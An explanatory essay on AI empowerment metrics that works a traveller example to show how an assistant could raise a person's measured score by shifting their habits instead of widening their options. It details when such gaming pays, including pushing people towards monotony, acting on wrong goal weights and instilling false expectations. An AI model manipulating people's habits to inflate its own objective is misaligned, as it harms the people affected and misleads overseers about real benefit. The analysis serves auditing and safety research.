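# How an AI assistant can raise a person's measured empowerment by changing their habits

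## What an empowerment score measures and where a person's habits enter it

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much a person, an animal or a machine can influence what happens next. A traveller with four open roads has more of it than a traveller with one. *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, proposed the measure as a utility function that any kind of agent could use for itself. Later researchers designed assistants, meaning AI systems that act, or learn to act, to raise a person's empowerment score.

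Any empowerment score needs an account of what the person can do. Several published versions also include what the person tends to do, which is sensible because people act largely from habit, and an option they never consider is worth less than it seems. Once habits are part of the score, an assistant can raise it in two ways. It can make a previously unreachable outcome reachable (option expansion), or it can change the person's habits and leave their options as they were (default shift). No published paper appears to set out the second route in full, and no experiment has tested it directly. The argument for it draws on information theory, models of limited rationality and recent work on AI assistance, and combining these takes some calculation.

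A small example shows how the quantities differ. A person can travel to four places: an office, a library, a swimming pool and a friend's house. They always reach the place they set out for, and they have one possible goal for each place. By habit, before thinking about the day's goal, they head for the office with probability 0.7 and for each of the other places with probability 0.1. The figures for this example were calculated from the published formulas and do not appear in any of the papers.

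### Why raise a person's ability to act

The more familiar kind of assistant infers a person's goal from their actions and then helps with it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) showed how this can fail in a grid-world simulation. Heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides, and an assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. When the assistant considered only two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference worked in all 100 trials, and the person reached the goal in 2.57 steps on average. When it treated every cell of the grid as a possible goal, the success rate fell to 50%. With a short list that left out the true goal, it was 55%. Typically, the assistant failed by pushing a block onto the cell the person wanted. The person then stopped beside the block, which left the assistant with no further evidence about the goal.

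An assistant that raised empowerment instead succeeded every time but took longer (4.8 steps). The person in these trials was a program that moved greedily towards its goal, so the results show a weakness of goal inference but provide little evidence about human behaviour. Du and colleagues also ran a study with human users on a simulated landing task, where a cruder substitute for empowerment raised the users' success rate. They conclude that goal inference is preferable when the list of goals is short and correct.

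*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives a more general reason not to infer a person's goals. Human preferences change, the same behaviour can fit different preferences, and predictions of preferences stay uncertain however much data an assistant collects. An assistant that widens the range of things a person could achieve doesn't need to know which of those things the person currently wants.

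### Empowerment as channel capacity

The original definition comes from the theory of communication. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as a signal sent and the later state of the agent's sensors as the signal received. The environment is the channel between the two, and a table of probabilities p(s|a) describes it: the chance of ending in state s after action a. Mutual information then measures, in bits, how much the later state reveals on average about which action the agent took:

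I(A;S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here p(s) is the overall probability of state s. The quantity depends on the channel and also on p(a), the frequency of each action. Klyubin and colleagues remove the second dependence by taking the maximum over every possible distribution of actions:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S)

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. In the 2005 paper, the "action" is a sequence of n actions and the sensor reading comes n steps later, but one step is enough for the example.

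Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the actions can produce (*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, 2014). A person who can reliably reach four different places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the road to the pool closes, the figure drops to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A second road to the library adds nothing, because the person could already get there. Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot controls four doors. One door is too small for the person and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening all four lets the person reach no more places than opening the right two.

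### The cost of departing from habit

Capacity treats all four journeys as equally available. A separate body of theory describes decision-makers that cannot weigh up every alternative. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, model deliberation as a change from one set of choice probabilities to another. The starting set is the default policy, written p0: the probabilities with which a person takes each action by habit, before thinking about the goal at hand. Deliberation moves the person to a new set p that suits the goal better, and the move has a cost. In the notation of Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, the decision-maker maximises the free energy

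E[U] − (1/β) KL(p‖p0)

The first term is the expected utility of acting according to p. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖p0) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / p0(a)]

The divergence is zero when p equals p0 and grows as p moves away from p0. For the traveller, it is ln(1/0.7), about 0.36, if they are certain to go to the office, and ln(1/0.1), about 2.30, if they are certain to go to the pool. The resource parameter β converts these amounts into units of utility, and the whole second term is the deviation cost. When β is large, a given departure from habit has a small deviation cost.

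The logarithm follows from three requirements that Ortega and colleagues place on the cost of narrowing a set of possibilities to a smaller one. The cost must depend continuously on the smaller set's probability given the larger one, it must rise as that probability falls, and the costs of successive narrowings must add up to the cost of the whole narrowing. Only a negative logarithm of the probability, multiplied by a positive constant, satisfies all three.

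The maximisation has an exact solution. The best new policy reweights the default by the exponential of utility,

p(a) ∝ p0(a) exp(βU(a))

and the best achievable value, after subtracting the cost, is

(1/β) ln Σ p0(a) exp(βU(a))

Suppose that reaching the place the person wants is worth 1, reaching any other place is worth 0, and β is 2. If the person wants to go to the office, the probability of going there rises from 0.70 to 0.95, and the value is 0.85. If the person wants to swim, the probability of going to the pool rises from 0.10 to 0.45, and the value is 0.25, which is the expected utility of 0.45 minus a penalty of 0.20 for deviating from the default policy. Both roads are open and both goals are worth the same, so the gap of 0.60 between the two values comes entirely from the default policy.

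Ortega and colleagues illustrate where the cost comes from with a decision-maker who draws candidate actions at random from p0 and accepts each one with a probability that grows with its utility. On average, the traveller inspects about 1.35 candidates before choosing when the goal is the office, and about 4.5 when the goal is the pool, because a traveller with this habit seldom thinks of the pool.

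As β approaches zero, the person acts on pure habit, and the values fall to 0.70 for the office and 0.10 for the pool. As β grows without limit, both values approach 1. However, if p0 gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the solution also gives it zero, whatever the value of β. This matters for anyone auditing such a score, because the formula cannot distinguish a place that never crosses the person's mind from a place that does not exist. A change of habit from zero to one per cent therefore looks the same in the formula as a new road to that place.

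Reading p0 as habit is also only one interpretation of the mathematics. Ortega and colleagues describe the starting distribution as prior knowledge about which choices are good. Ortega and Lee prove that the same maximisation is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary, who subtracts costs from the decision-maker's payoffs and incurs a penalty for doing so. The decision-maker does not reason about the cost of deliberating in either account. It tries to maximise utility but runs out of resources, and its behaviour looks like a trade-off to an outside observer. The deviation cost therefore need not match any effort the person feels.

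### A default policy is not a preset option

A person's default policy is the set of probabilities with which they take each action before considering the goal. The word "default" can also mean a preset option, which is part of how a choice is arranged and takes effect if the person makes no choice. For example, an employer may enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they object, or a navigation app may fill in the office as the destination each morning.

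A preset and a default policy can each change without the other. The traveller's habit of going to the office exists whether or not an app fills in an address, and someone who overrides the app every morning has the office as a preset but a default policy of going elsewhere. A preset can influence p0 if people leave it in place and grow used to the result, but how strongly is an empirical question. A preset changes the channel, because it changes which outcome follows from doing nothing, though the channel's capacity stays at 2 bits as long as all four places remain reachable. A default shift changes only the weights in p0.

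### Published scores, with and without habits

Plain channel capacity is a maximum over all distributions of actions, so it depends only on the channel and not on the person's default policy, which is how they actually behave. Du and colleagues point out that the distribution inside the maximum is used only to compute the capacity and never to generate behaviour. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the field, also separates the distribution that achieves capacity from the one that governs what an agent does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the maximising distribution as a device for scoring a state, not a forecast of what the human will do. An assistant whose score is the exact capacity therefore gains nothing by shifting the person's default policy. For example,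 the traveller's capacity is 2 bits with or without a 70% habit of going to the office.

Estimates of capacity deserve more suspicion because habits can enter them even though the definition excludes habits. Du and colleagues simulated many sequences of moves, assuming the person could move into any free neighbouring cell, and measured how varied the end states were. If a developer replaced those simulated moves with recordings of how people really behave, the estimate would depend on those people's habits.

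Capacity is unaffected by habits, but it has a serious defect in that it ignores whether the person can use the options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct environments in which an assistant that maximises capacity prefers an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal. For instance, ten independent light switches are worth 10 bits and would score higher than the traveller's four roads. Heitzig and Potham add that such an assistant would offer people as many options as possible, even if the choice became confusing. Later scores include some model of behaviour in large part because of such objections.

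One of them is effective empowerment, from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* by Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024). It keeps the mutual information between a person's action and a later state but drops the maximum. Instead, it uses the information under the policies the human and the assistant currently follow, summed over time with later steps discounted. The practical reason is that a learning system has samples of people's current behaviour but not of the behaviour that would achieve capacity. Myers, Ellis and colleagues also see an advantage in using current behaviour, because the assistant then concentrates only on the futures that people's useful behaviour leads towards.

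In the example, a traveller who acts purely on habit has an effective empowerment of 1.36 bits over one journey. If the same traveller came to visit the four places equally often, it would be 2 bits, even with the same roads. The measure depends on the traveller's whole current policy, including deliberate choices, and not only on the default. A traveller with the same office habit, equally frequent goals and the β of 2 used above goes to the office on about 56% of days and scores about 1.69 bits. The measure has no explicit penalty for departing from habit, and habits affect the score only through what the person ends up doing.

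Myers and colleagues prove that, over long horizons, high effective empowerment guarantees the human a minimum level of average reward. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards are spread evenly over the states of the environment, and that the human pursues them rationally but with some noise. Both assumptions are strong, and a person with a narrow routine may satisfy neither, so the guarantee may not hold when an assistant raises that person's empowerment score by changing the routine.

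Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric has a habitual policy written into it. They define power through goals: for each goal a person might have, the assistant estimates the probability V that the person would attain it. Individual power is then

log₂ Σ V^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and the exponent ζ, which they set to 2, favours reliable attainment over uncertain attainment. A person who can attain any of k goals for sure has log₂ k bits, so the traveller would again score 2 bits if perfectly rational. To estimate V, however, the assistant assumes that the person acts on habit with probability ν and makes a noisy, goal-directed choice with probability 1 − ν. Their symbol for the habitual policy is π⁰, and it also reflects social norms. The goal-directed part has its own rationality parameter β, with higher values for fewer mistakes.

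Under the model of limited rationality, an assistant that can offer any number of options, each serving a different goal, offers roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) of them. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six, whereas a capacity maximiser would keep adding more.

It also lets habits change the score, and a designer may be surprised that more rigid habits can raise it. For the traveller with ν = 0.5, β = 2 and ζ = 2, if the habit is the same whatever the goal, an even habit gives a power of −0.11 bits (negative values are legitimate in this metric and indicate little control). The 70% office habit gives −0.01, and a habit of always going to the office gives +0.15. The score rises because the exponent squares the probabilities, which gives more credit for attaining one goal reliably than for attaining several now and then. An assistant able to reshape habits could therefore raise the score by making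 this traveller's life more monotonous.

Heitzig and Potham note part of this, writing that β may vary from state to state, which gives the assistant an incentive to choose states with a larger β. They do not present this as a flaw, since they want the assistant to improve human cognition, and a calm room or a clear explanation would raise β in a way most people would welcome. By the same logic, an assistant would gain from choosing states with a lower ν whenever goal-directed choice attains the goals better than habit does. They also describe an effect similar to the default shift that concerns beliefs. The metric includes people's expectations about one another's behaviour, and they accept that the assistant might instil false expectations where accurate ones would make people less able to attain their goals.

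They also warn that a faulty training process could produce a model of the world that is convenient but wrong, and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about ν, π⁰, β and the expectations. The score can then rise because the assistant overestimates how favourable a person's habits are, even though the habits haven't changed. An auditor who sees only the score cannot distinguish this from a rise that occurs because the assistant has made the person's habits more favourable.

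The simulation in the 2025 paper does not settle how much weight these concerns deserve, because its small grid gave the simulated robot no way to change anyone's habits. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way. The largest gains in the person's power came from access to regions that had been unreachable, which is a simple expansion of their options.

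*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the metric, replacing the fixed mixture of habit and choice with any given model of how people act when they have a particular goal. In this model, people's behaviour can depend on what the assistant has already done, but not on its plans, which they cannot observe. If the model includes how habits form, an assistant that plans ahead can predict how its actions will change later behaviour and count the resulting gain in power towards its objective. An assistant whose model treats habits as fixed cannot aim to change them, and it will also fail to detect any changes it causes.

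In 2026, Heitzig and Potham repeat the warning about wishful thinking, again singling out the model of human behaviour. They also connect the metric to the known problems of predictions that alter what they predict and of learning systems whose policy changes their own effective reward. They ask for thorough, independent attempts to break the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the 2026 metric with channel capacity but do not claim that either is a safe objective by itself.

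### Two scores with an explicit deviation cost

These published scores account for habits through a model of what people do. Their effect is easier to isolate in a score that includes p0 and directly penalizes departures from it. Two such scores can be built from parts of the formulas above.

The free-energy score asks how well the person could do, after paying the deviation cost, for each goal the person might have, and then averages:

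Σ w(g) (1/β) ln Σ p0(a) exp(βU(g,a))

The outer sum is over goals, where w(g) is the weight of goal g and U(g,a) is the utility of action a for someone with that goal. If the traveller's four goals have equal weights, the sum is the average of 0.85, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which is about 0.40.

The capacity score with deviation cost keeps the information-theoretic idea and needs no goals:

max over p of [I(A;S) − (1/β) KL(p‖p0)]

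To score highly, a person must be able to produce varied, distinguishable outcomes without straying far from habit. With β = 2, the best compromise for the traveller sends 39% of journeys to the office and about 20% to each of the other places, which gives a score of 1.78 bits. As β grows without limit, the penalty for departing from habit disappears and the score rises to the plain capacity of 2 bits. As β approaches zero, the person cannot depart from habit, and the score falls to 1.36 bits, the same as the effective empowerment of the purely habitual traveller. In the free-energy score, β converts information into utility, while in the capacity score both terms are already amounts of information and β only sets their relative weight. The same value of β therefore does not describe the same flexibility in the two scores.

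The traveller's roads are the same in every case. If the first score weights the four goals equally, both scores are highest when the traveller habitually goes to the four places equally often, whereas the 2025 metric was highest for the most monotonous habit.

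## Calculating how much a change of habit adds to the score

An assistant that can even out the traveller's habit can raise both of the scores that include an explicit deviation cost, even if it opens no roads. A little algebra on the deviation cost gives the size of the gain.

### Splitting the deviation cost

Let π_g be the goal-directed policy for goal g, meaning the probabilities with which the person acts once they have that goal in mind. The average of these policies, π̄ = Σ w(g) π_g, describes how often the person takes each action overall. For any goal and action, the logarithm inside the KL divergence splits into a sum:

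ln [π_g(a) / p0(a)] = ln [π_g(a) / π̄(a)] + ln [π̄(a) / p0(a)]

Averaging both sides over the goals, and over the actions the person takes for each goal, gives

Σ w(g) KL(π_g‖p0) = I(G;A) + KL(π̄‖p0)

Here I(G;A) is the mutual information between goals and actions, or how much one can learn on average about a person's goal from their journey. It is zero for someone who behaves the same way whatever they want. KL(π̄‖p0), the mismatch term, measures how far the person's overall behaviour differs from their default policy. The equation is a standard result, which *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) uses under the name "compensation identity".

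Only the mismatch term contains the default policy, p0. Suppose the roads stay the same and the traveller keeps making the same journeys for the same goals, but their default policy changes from p0 to π̄. The mismatch term falls to zero and the free-energy score rises by KL(π̄‖p0)/β. The full gain is usually larger, because the traveller can also adjust their goal-directed policies to the new default.

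### The best default policy in published work

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, found that when a decision-maker faces several tasks, the default policy that maximises the average free energy is the average of the task-specific policies. This leaves I(G;A) as the only penalty for deviating from the default. The problem then has the same form as one in rate-distortion theory, the study of how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, leaves the reference distribution free and likewise finds that it must equal the average policy at the optimum.

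Researchers have applied this result in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) penalise an agent for departing from a default policy, and train the default alongside the agent. A simulated humanoid has to walk to reach any target, so walking belongs in the default and only the steering depends on the goal. Learning the default made training considerably faster on some tasks. Galashov and colleagues also note that the average penalty is at least as large as the mutual information, and the difference they identify is the mismatch term. In a follow-up, *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) describe the best default as equivalent to picking a task at random and then acting as an expert in that task would.

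In all of this work, the default belongs to the decision-maker whose performance matters, and improving that default is a sensible engineering aim. The result means something different when the default belongs to a person and a separate system earns a higher score by changing it, a case that none of these papers covers.

Galashov and colleagues had to leave the goal out of the default policy's inputs, because a default policy that receives the goal copies the agent's policy, which removes the penalty. Something similar could happen with human habits that respond to cues. Suppose the traveller habitually goes to the pool whenever a swimming bag is by the door, and the bag is there only on days when they want to swim. Going to the pool is then no departure from habit. With a perfect cue for every goal, the deviation cost would be zero and the free-energy score would reach its maximum of 1.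 If a designer lets p0 depend on context, the assistant can therefore reduce I(G;A)/β as well as the mismatch cost.

### What an even habit is worth

The four-destination example can show the size of these effects, with a stronger habit than before. The traveller now heads for the office with probability 0.85 and for the library, the pool and the friend's house with probability 0.05 each. The utilities are the same as before, and the four goals have equal weight. Setting exp(β) to 21, so that β is about 3.04, keeps the arithmetic simple. For each goal, the sum inside the logarithm is 21p0(g) + (1 − p0(g)), and the value is

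ln(1 + 20 p0(g)) / β

That comes to 0.949 for the office and 0.228 for each of the other places, an average of 0.408. With an even habit, every goal has a value of 0.589, so the average is also 0.589. Shifting the default raises the score by 0.180, or 44%, even though all four roads were open throughout.

The table breaks each score down into its parts. The middle row shows the habit that results if the default policy moves once to the traveller's average behaviour.

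| Default policy | Expected utility | I(G;A)/β | Mismatch cost | Free-energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% office, 5% each other place | 0.642 | 0.158 | 0.076 | 0.408 |
| 57% office, 14% each other place | 0.826 | 0.254 | 0.031 | 0.541 |
| 25% each place | 0.875 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.589 |

The mismatch cost disappears as expected, but the total deviation cost rises from 0.234 to 0.286. The even habit makes it worthwhile for the traveller to follow their goals more closely, so I(G;A) grows. The probability that they reach the pool when they want to swim rises from 52.5% to 87.5%, while the probability that they reach the office when they want to go there falls from 99% to 87.5%. An auditor who looked for default shifts by checking for a fall in the deviation cost would miss this one.

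A mismatch of zero also doesn't guarantee that the default is the best one. In this model, a traveller whose habit is to go to the office with probability 1 can never do anything else, so their average behaviour matches their habit perfectly. Their score is only 0.25, and an even habit would more than double it.

The gain also depends on β, which sets how easily the traveller departs from habit. For the same two habits, the gain is 0.006 when β is 0.1, 0.14 when β is 2 and 0.045 when β is 20. It peaks at about 0.185 when β is near 3.5, so the example is close to the most favourable case for the assistant. The gain is small when β is very low because the traveller acts almost entirely on habit, and a habit that serves one goal better serves the others worse by about the same amount. It is also small when β is very high, because the traveller can easily depart from any habit.

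The change in the middle row of the table could also happen without an assistant. Genewein and Braun calculate the best default by alternately finding the best policy for each task given the default and resetting the default to the average of those policies. For the traveller, successive rounds give scores of 0.408, 0.541 and 0.583, which approach 0.589. People whose habits gradually follow their own behaviour would go through a similar process unaided. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an artificial learner of this kind, whose default tracks its own long-run action frequencies. Before attributing the rise to the assistant, an auditor would need to estimate how far the score would have risen anyway.

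### When some goals are rare

The equal weights in the example are the designer's assumption, and an 85% habit may mean that the person usually wants to go to the office. Suppose the goals occur in the same proportions as the habit, with the office as the goal on 85% of days and each other place on 5%. The original habit then scores 0.841. The maximum score is 0.851, which comes from a habit of 97% for the office and 1% for each other place, even though the original habit matches the goals exactly.

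In exchange for this small increase, the traveller does worse on the rare days. When they want to swim, the probability of reaching the pool falls from 52.5% to 17.5%. Average utility falls from 0.922 to 0.875, but the deviation cost falls by slightly more, from 0.081 to 0.024. If one of the three lesser goals arose on fewer than one day in 24, the best habit would give it a probability of zero, and the traveller would never pursue it.

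Wrong weights can do more damage. An assistant that assumed equal weights would move this traveller to an even habit and record a rise from 0.408 to 0.589, when the score under the correct weights would fall from 0.841 to 0.589.

### Opening a road or changing a habit

If the weights are equal again but the road to the friend's house is closed, the traveller still sets out for it 5% of the time out of habit and reaches no destination. The friend's house then contributes nothing to the score, which falls from 0.408 to 0.351.

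Suppose the assistant can either reopen the road or change the habit. Reopening the road restores the lost 0.057. Leaving it closed and changing the habit to a probability of one third for each of the three remaining places adds 0.151, more than two and a half times as much. Once the habit has changed, reopening the road adds nothing, because the new habit gives zero probability to going there. The KL divergence is well defined only if the new policy gives zero probability to every action that has zero probability under the default (Gottwald and Braun, 2018, *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*).

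The result depends on where the traveller starts. If the habit was already even across all four places when the road closed, reopening it is the better choice:

| Default policy when the road closes | Score | Gain from reopening the road | Gain from changing the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% office, 5% each other place | 0.351 | 0.057 | 0.151 |
| 25% each place | 0.441 | 0.147 | 0.060 |

In this example, an assistant meant to raise the score has more reason to change a person's habits when those habits are narrow. A new option adds little to such a person's score, because they would rarely think of using it.

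An assistant that evaluates one step at a time can also get stuck. Once the traveller habitually chooses each of the three open places with probability one third, the score is 0.502, and reopening the road to the friend's house doesn't change it. Reopening the road and then making the habit even across all four places would raise the score to 0.589, but the assistant would find this improvement only by planning both steps together. Otherwise, it leaves the friend's house closed and the traveller out of the habit of going there.

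### An action that is fairly good for everything

So far, the most varied habit available has always been the best under equal weights. That changes if one action serves every goal moderately well. Suppose a community centre opens with a quiet room, a shelf of books, a small pool and a café that the friend likes. Going there is worth 0.6 whatever the traveller's goal.

The habit with the highest free-energy score is now to go to the community centre every day. Each goal then has a value of 0.6, with no deviation cost, compared with 0.589 for an even habit across the original four places. I(G;A) is zero, so someone watching the traveller's journeys would learn nothing about what they wanted. Average utility falls from 0.875 under the even habit to 0.6. This is also below the 0.642 under the original office habit, even though that habit's score was only 0.408. Whether the change is a real gain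 depends on whether the deviation cost represents a burden that the person bears.

The best habit changes abruptly as the value of the centre rises. It excludes the centre at 0.58 and consists only of the centre at 0.6. The threshold is 0.589, the score of the even habit without the centre. It rises with β, from about 0.48 when β is 2 to about 0.73 when β is 5. A lower β means a person finds it harder to depart from habit, so a more mediocre action can score best in the formula if it never requires a decision.

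Genewein and Braun published a smaller example of the same effect. Their decision-maker faces two equally likely tasks. One action is worth 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, a second action has the reverse values, a compromise is worth 0.7 in both, and a fourth action is worthless. With β at 100, the best default divides its probability equally between the two specialised actions. With β at 1, it puts all its probability on the compromise, which the decision-maker then takes in both tasks. The default changes when 1/β is about 0.55. Genewein and Braun present this as the formation of an abstraction, in which a decision-maker with limited resources treats different situations as the same, rather than as a fault.

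A default can also lose options even when the deviation cost matters little. In another simulation, the decision-maker drew patterns on a three-by-three grid for three tasks. Some of the best patterns for one task were also the best for another, and the optimal default gave zero probability to patterns that were equally good for one of these tasks but not the other. Dropping them did not reduce the decision-maker's utility and made its behaviour easier to predict. By the same reasoning, an assistant could raise a free-energy score by removing from someone's habits every option that a more general one can replace. The person would lose nothing unless the general option later failed or their goals changed.

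### The capacity score pulls towards variety

The capacity score with deviation cost treats the community centre in the opposite way. Someone who goes there every day, with a default probability of zero for everywhere else, can produce only one outcome, so their score is zero bits. If the centre counts as a fifth distinct outcome, the highest-scoring habit is to go to all five places equally often, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

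The difference comes from the role of information in the two scores. Fox contrasts rate-distortion problems, in which a designer tries to keep the flow of information low, with capacity-cost problems, in which the designer tries to raise the amount of information a channel can carry while limiting the cost of using it. The free-energy score at its best default is a rate-distortion problem, since it treats information about the person's goals as a cost. The capacity score resembles a capacity-cost problem, because it measures information about outcomes. An assistant could therefore push the same person towards monotony under the free-energy score and towards variety under the capacity score.

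When each action reliably leads to its own outcome, I(A;S) equals the entropy of the person's actions, a measure of how varied they are. If the cost weight 1/β is also 1, the score to maximise becomes

2 Σ p(a) log₂ [√p0(a) / p(a)]

The best p is proportional to the square root of p0, and the maximum is

2 log₂ Σ √p0(a)

Without the community centre, this expression equals 1.34 bits for the original 85% habit and 2 bits for an even one. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) defines Rényi entropy, a family of measures of how spread out a distribution is. By that definition, the expression is the Rényi entropy of order 1/2. Another formula in the paper extends the result to any positive β, for which the score is the Rényi entropy of the default policy with order 1/(1 + β).

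For a person with reliable and distinct options, this capacity score measures how varied their habits are. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary entropy of the habit, which is 0.85 bits for the original habit. As β grows without limit, the score approaches the logarithm of the number of actions that have nonzero probability under the habit.

Because of the square root, a small change in habit can raise the score noticeably. Suppose a fifth place is open but the traveller never thinks of it. If the cost weight is 1 and an assistant moves one percentage point of habit from the office to that place, the score rises from 1.34 to 1.51 bits. The assistant could repeat this with a sixth and a seventh place. A few passing suggestions might therefore raise the measured score while hardly changing where the person goes by habit.

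### When an assistant has reason to change habits

The algebra shows that changing a person's habits can raise their score. Three further conditions determine whether an assistant would have reason to do this instead of expanding the person's options.

First, the score has to use the person's current default policy. A change of habit enters the score directly if the designer re-estimates p0 from recent behaviour each time the assistant's performance is measured, but not if p0 is fixed in advance. Machine-learning research includes both designs. Fox describes replacing the optimised reference distribution with a fixed one, which simplifies the calculation, while *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) fits the default to the policies that a planner has previously produced. An adaptive default can be useful for guiding a machine's own learning, but a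 designer who used the same updating rule in an assistant's score would give the assistant an incentive to change the person's habits, possibly without noticing.

Second, the assistant must be able to influence the default, and its planning or training must give it credit for doing so. An assistant that follows the 2026 proposal by Heitzig and Potham meets this condition if its model of human behaviour includes how habits form. An assistant that learns by trial and error does not need such a model. If its reward is the measured score, and some of its actions happen to make people's habits more favourable, training will reinforce those actions. The training period must be long enough for the habits to change while the assistant is still receiving credit.

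Third, changing the habit must be the better option once effort and time are taken into account. In the example with the closed road, the habit change adds 0.094 more to the score than reopening the road, so an assistant that subtracts its effort from the score would prefer the habit change even if it took somewhat more effort. If the assistant has the time and resources for both, it may do both. The choice also depends on the designer's rule for selecting actions. Heitzig and Potham have their assistant choose at random, with probabilities that rise with the long-term score, partly because any metric of power is likely to miss something important. Such an assistant would be more likely to choose the habit change but wouldn't always do so.

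A road can be useful on the day it opens, but a new habit may take weeks or months to form, and this delay lowers the value of changing a habit. Suppose the assistant values each journey 1% less than the one before, and the whole gain from the new habit arrives only once the habit is fully formed. If both gains then last indefinitely, reopening the road is better whenever the habit takes more than about 97 journeys to change.

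## Judging whether a higher score is a real gain for the person

### The case for a better habit

A change of habit that raises a person's score may also make the person better off. If departing from habit takes real effort, someone whose habits suit their goals needs less effort, or achieves more with the effort they make. For example, when the traveller's four goals are equally frequent, replacing the 85% office habit with an even one raises the share of days on which they reach the place they want from 64% to 87.5%. People pay coaches to help them change their routines for much the same benefit.

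*Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) supports part of this argument with an experiment on nudges, which influence a choice by altering how it is presented without removing any options. The researchers treat a nudge as reducing the effort of particular steps of thinking, and they let an algorithm decide which steps to make easier. They recruited 150 people online to choose among six gambles in a series of games. Some of the payoffs were hidden, and uncovering one could take up to four clicks, each of which lost the participant one point. In some games the researchers removed six points of these deductions at random, and in others the algorithm chose which six to remove. Participants earned an average of 81.55 points per game with the random reductions and 89.66 with the algorithm's. With the algorithm's reductions, they chose better gambles and also lost slightly fewer points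 to clicks (3.48 against 3.99).

The algorithm had an easier task in the experiment than an assistant would have in daily life. Clicks cost the participants money, so the design ensured that thinking was a burden. Everyone wanted points, and the algorithm had access to the hidden payoffs when it chose which ones to make cheap to uncover. An assistant that changes someone's habits can only estimate what the person wants and whether departing from habit is a burden.

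The designer's aim matters too. Callaway and colleagues list three aims for a nudge: making people more likely to take a particular action, improving their choices, or improving their choices after subtracting the effort of choosing. They optimised the third, which is close to the free-energy score, but say their method would work for any of them.

### When the designer's goal weights are wrong

The even habit helped because the traveller's goals were equally frequent. For the traveller who wants the office on 85% of days, the same change lowers the true free-energy value and reduces the success rate from 92% to 87.5%, because the old habit suited how often they have each goal. The score still rises if the designer weights the goals equally.

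Deviation cost accounts for 0.206 of the 0.253 loss in true value. A person who used to set off for the office almost without thinking now has to make a decision on most mornings.

Once a score includes habits, its weights determine which habits count as good, so equal weights amount to a claim about what the person wants. A designer may still choose them because they look neutral and empowerment was meant to avoid guessing people's goals. The claim doesn't have to be exactly right for the traveller to benefit from the even habit. That habit raises the free-energy value as long as the office is the goal on fewer than half of all days and the other three goals share the rest equally. It raises the success rate as long as the office is the goal on fewer than three quarters of days. Between these limits, the person succeeds more often, but the added deviation cost outweighs the extra success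 in the formula.

An average over many users can contain the same error. Suppose every user has the 85% office habit, but some want all four places equally often and the others want the office on 85% of days. An assistant that gives everyone an even habit records a gain of 0.180 for each user. The true average rises only if more than 58% of users want all four places equally often. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about consumer labels, whose effect on welfare depends on how they change the variance of people's mistakes as well as on their average effect.

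*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell, 2020) also separates cases in which the designer of a preset option agrees with people about the value of an activity from cases in which they disagree. It finds that when they agree, choosing the preset that minimises a weighted count of the people who reject it is approximately optimal. A designer with the wrong goal weights disagrees in this way with the user, probably without knowing it.

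### Three readings of the deviation cost

Even with the right weights, a higher free-energy score is a gain to the person only to the extent that the deviation cost is a cost to them. Economists face the same problem with the 401(k), a retirement savings plan that many American employers offer. Employees often keep whatever contribution rate the employer has preset, as if changing it were expensive. In the model of Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, a person who faces the preset d chooses the option x that maximises

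u(x) − γ·1{x ≠ d}

Here u(x) is the value of the option, and γ is the "as-if" cost of choosing anything other than the preset. The person's welfare is

u(x) − θγ·1{x ≠ d}

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the as-if cost that the person really bears. A preset is not a default policy, and γ is a fixed charge whereas the deviation cost grows with the distance from habit. The treatment of welfare carries over all the same: the traveller's true value is their expected utility minus θ times the deviation cost.

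If the cost is real effort, such as the hassle of working out what to do, θ is 1. The free-energy score then measures the person's welfare correctly, provided the goal weights and utilities are right. This reading implies that a dull but effortless routine can be better for someone than a rewarding life full of decisions.

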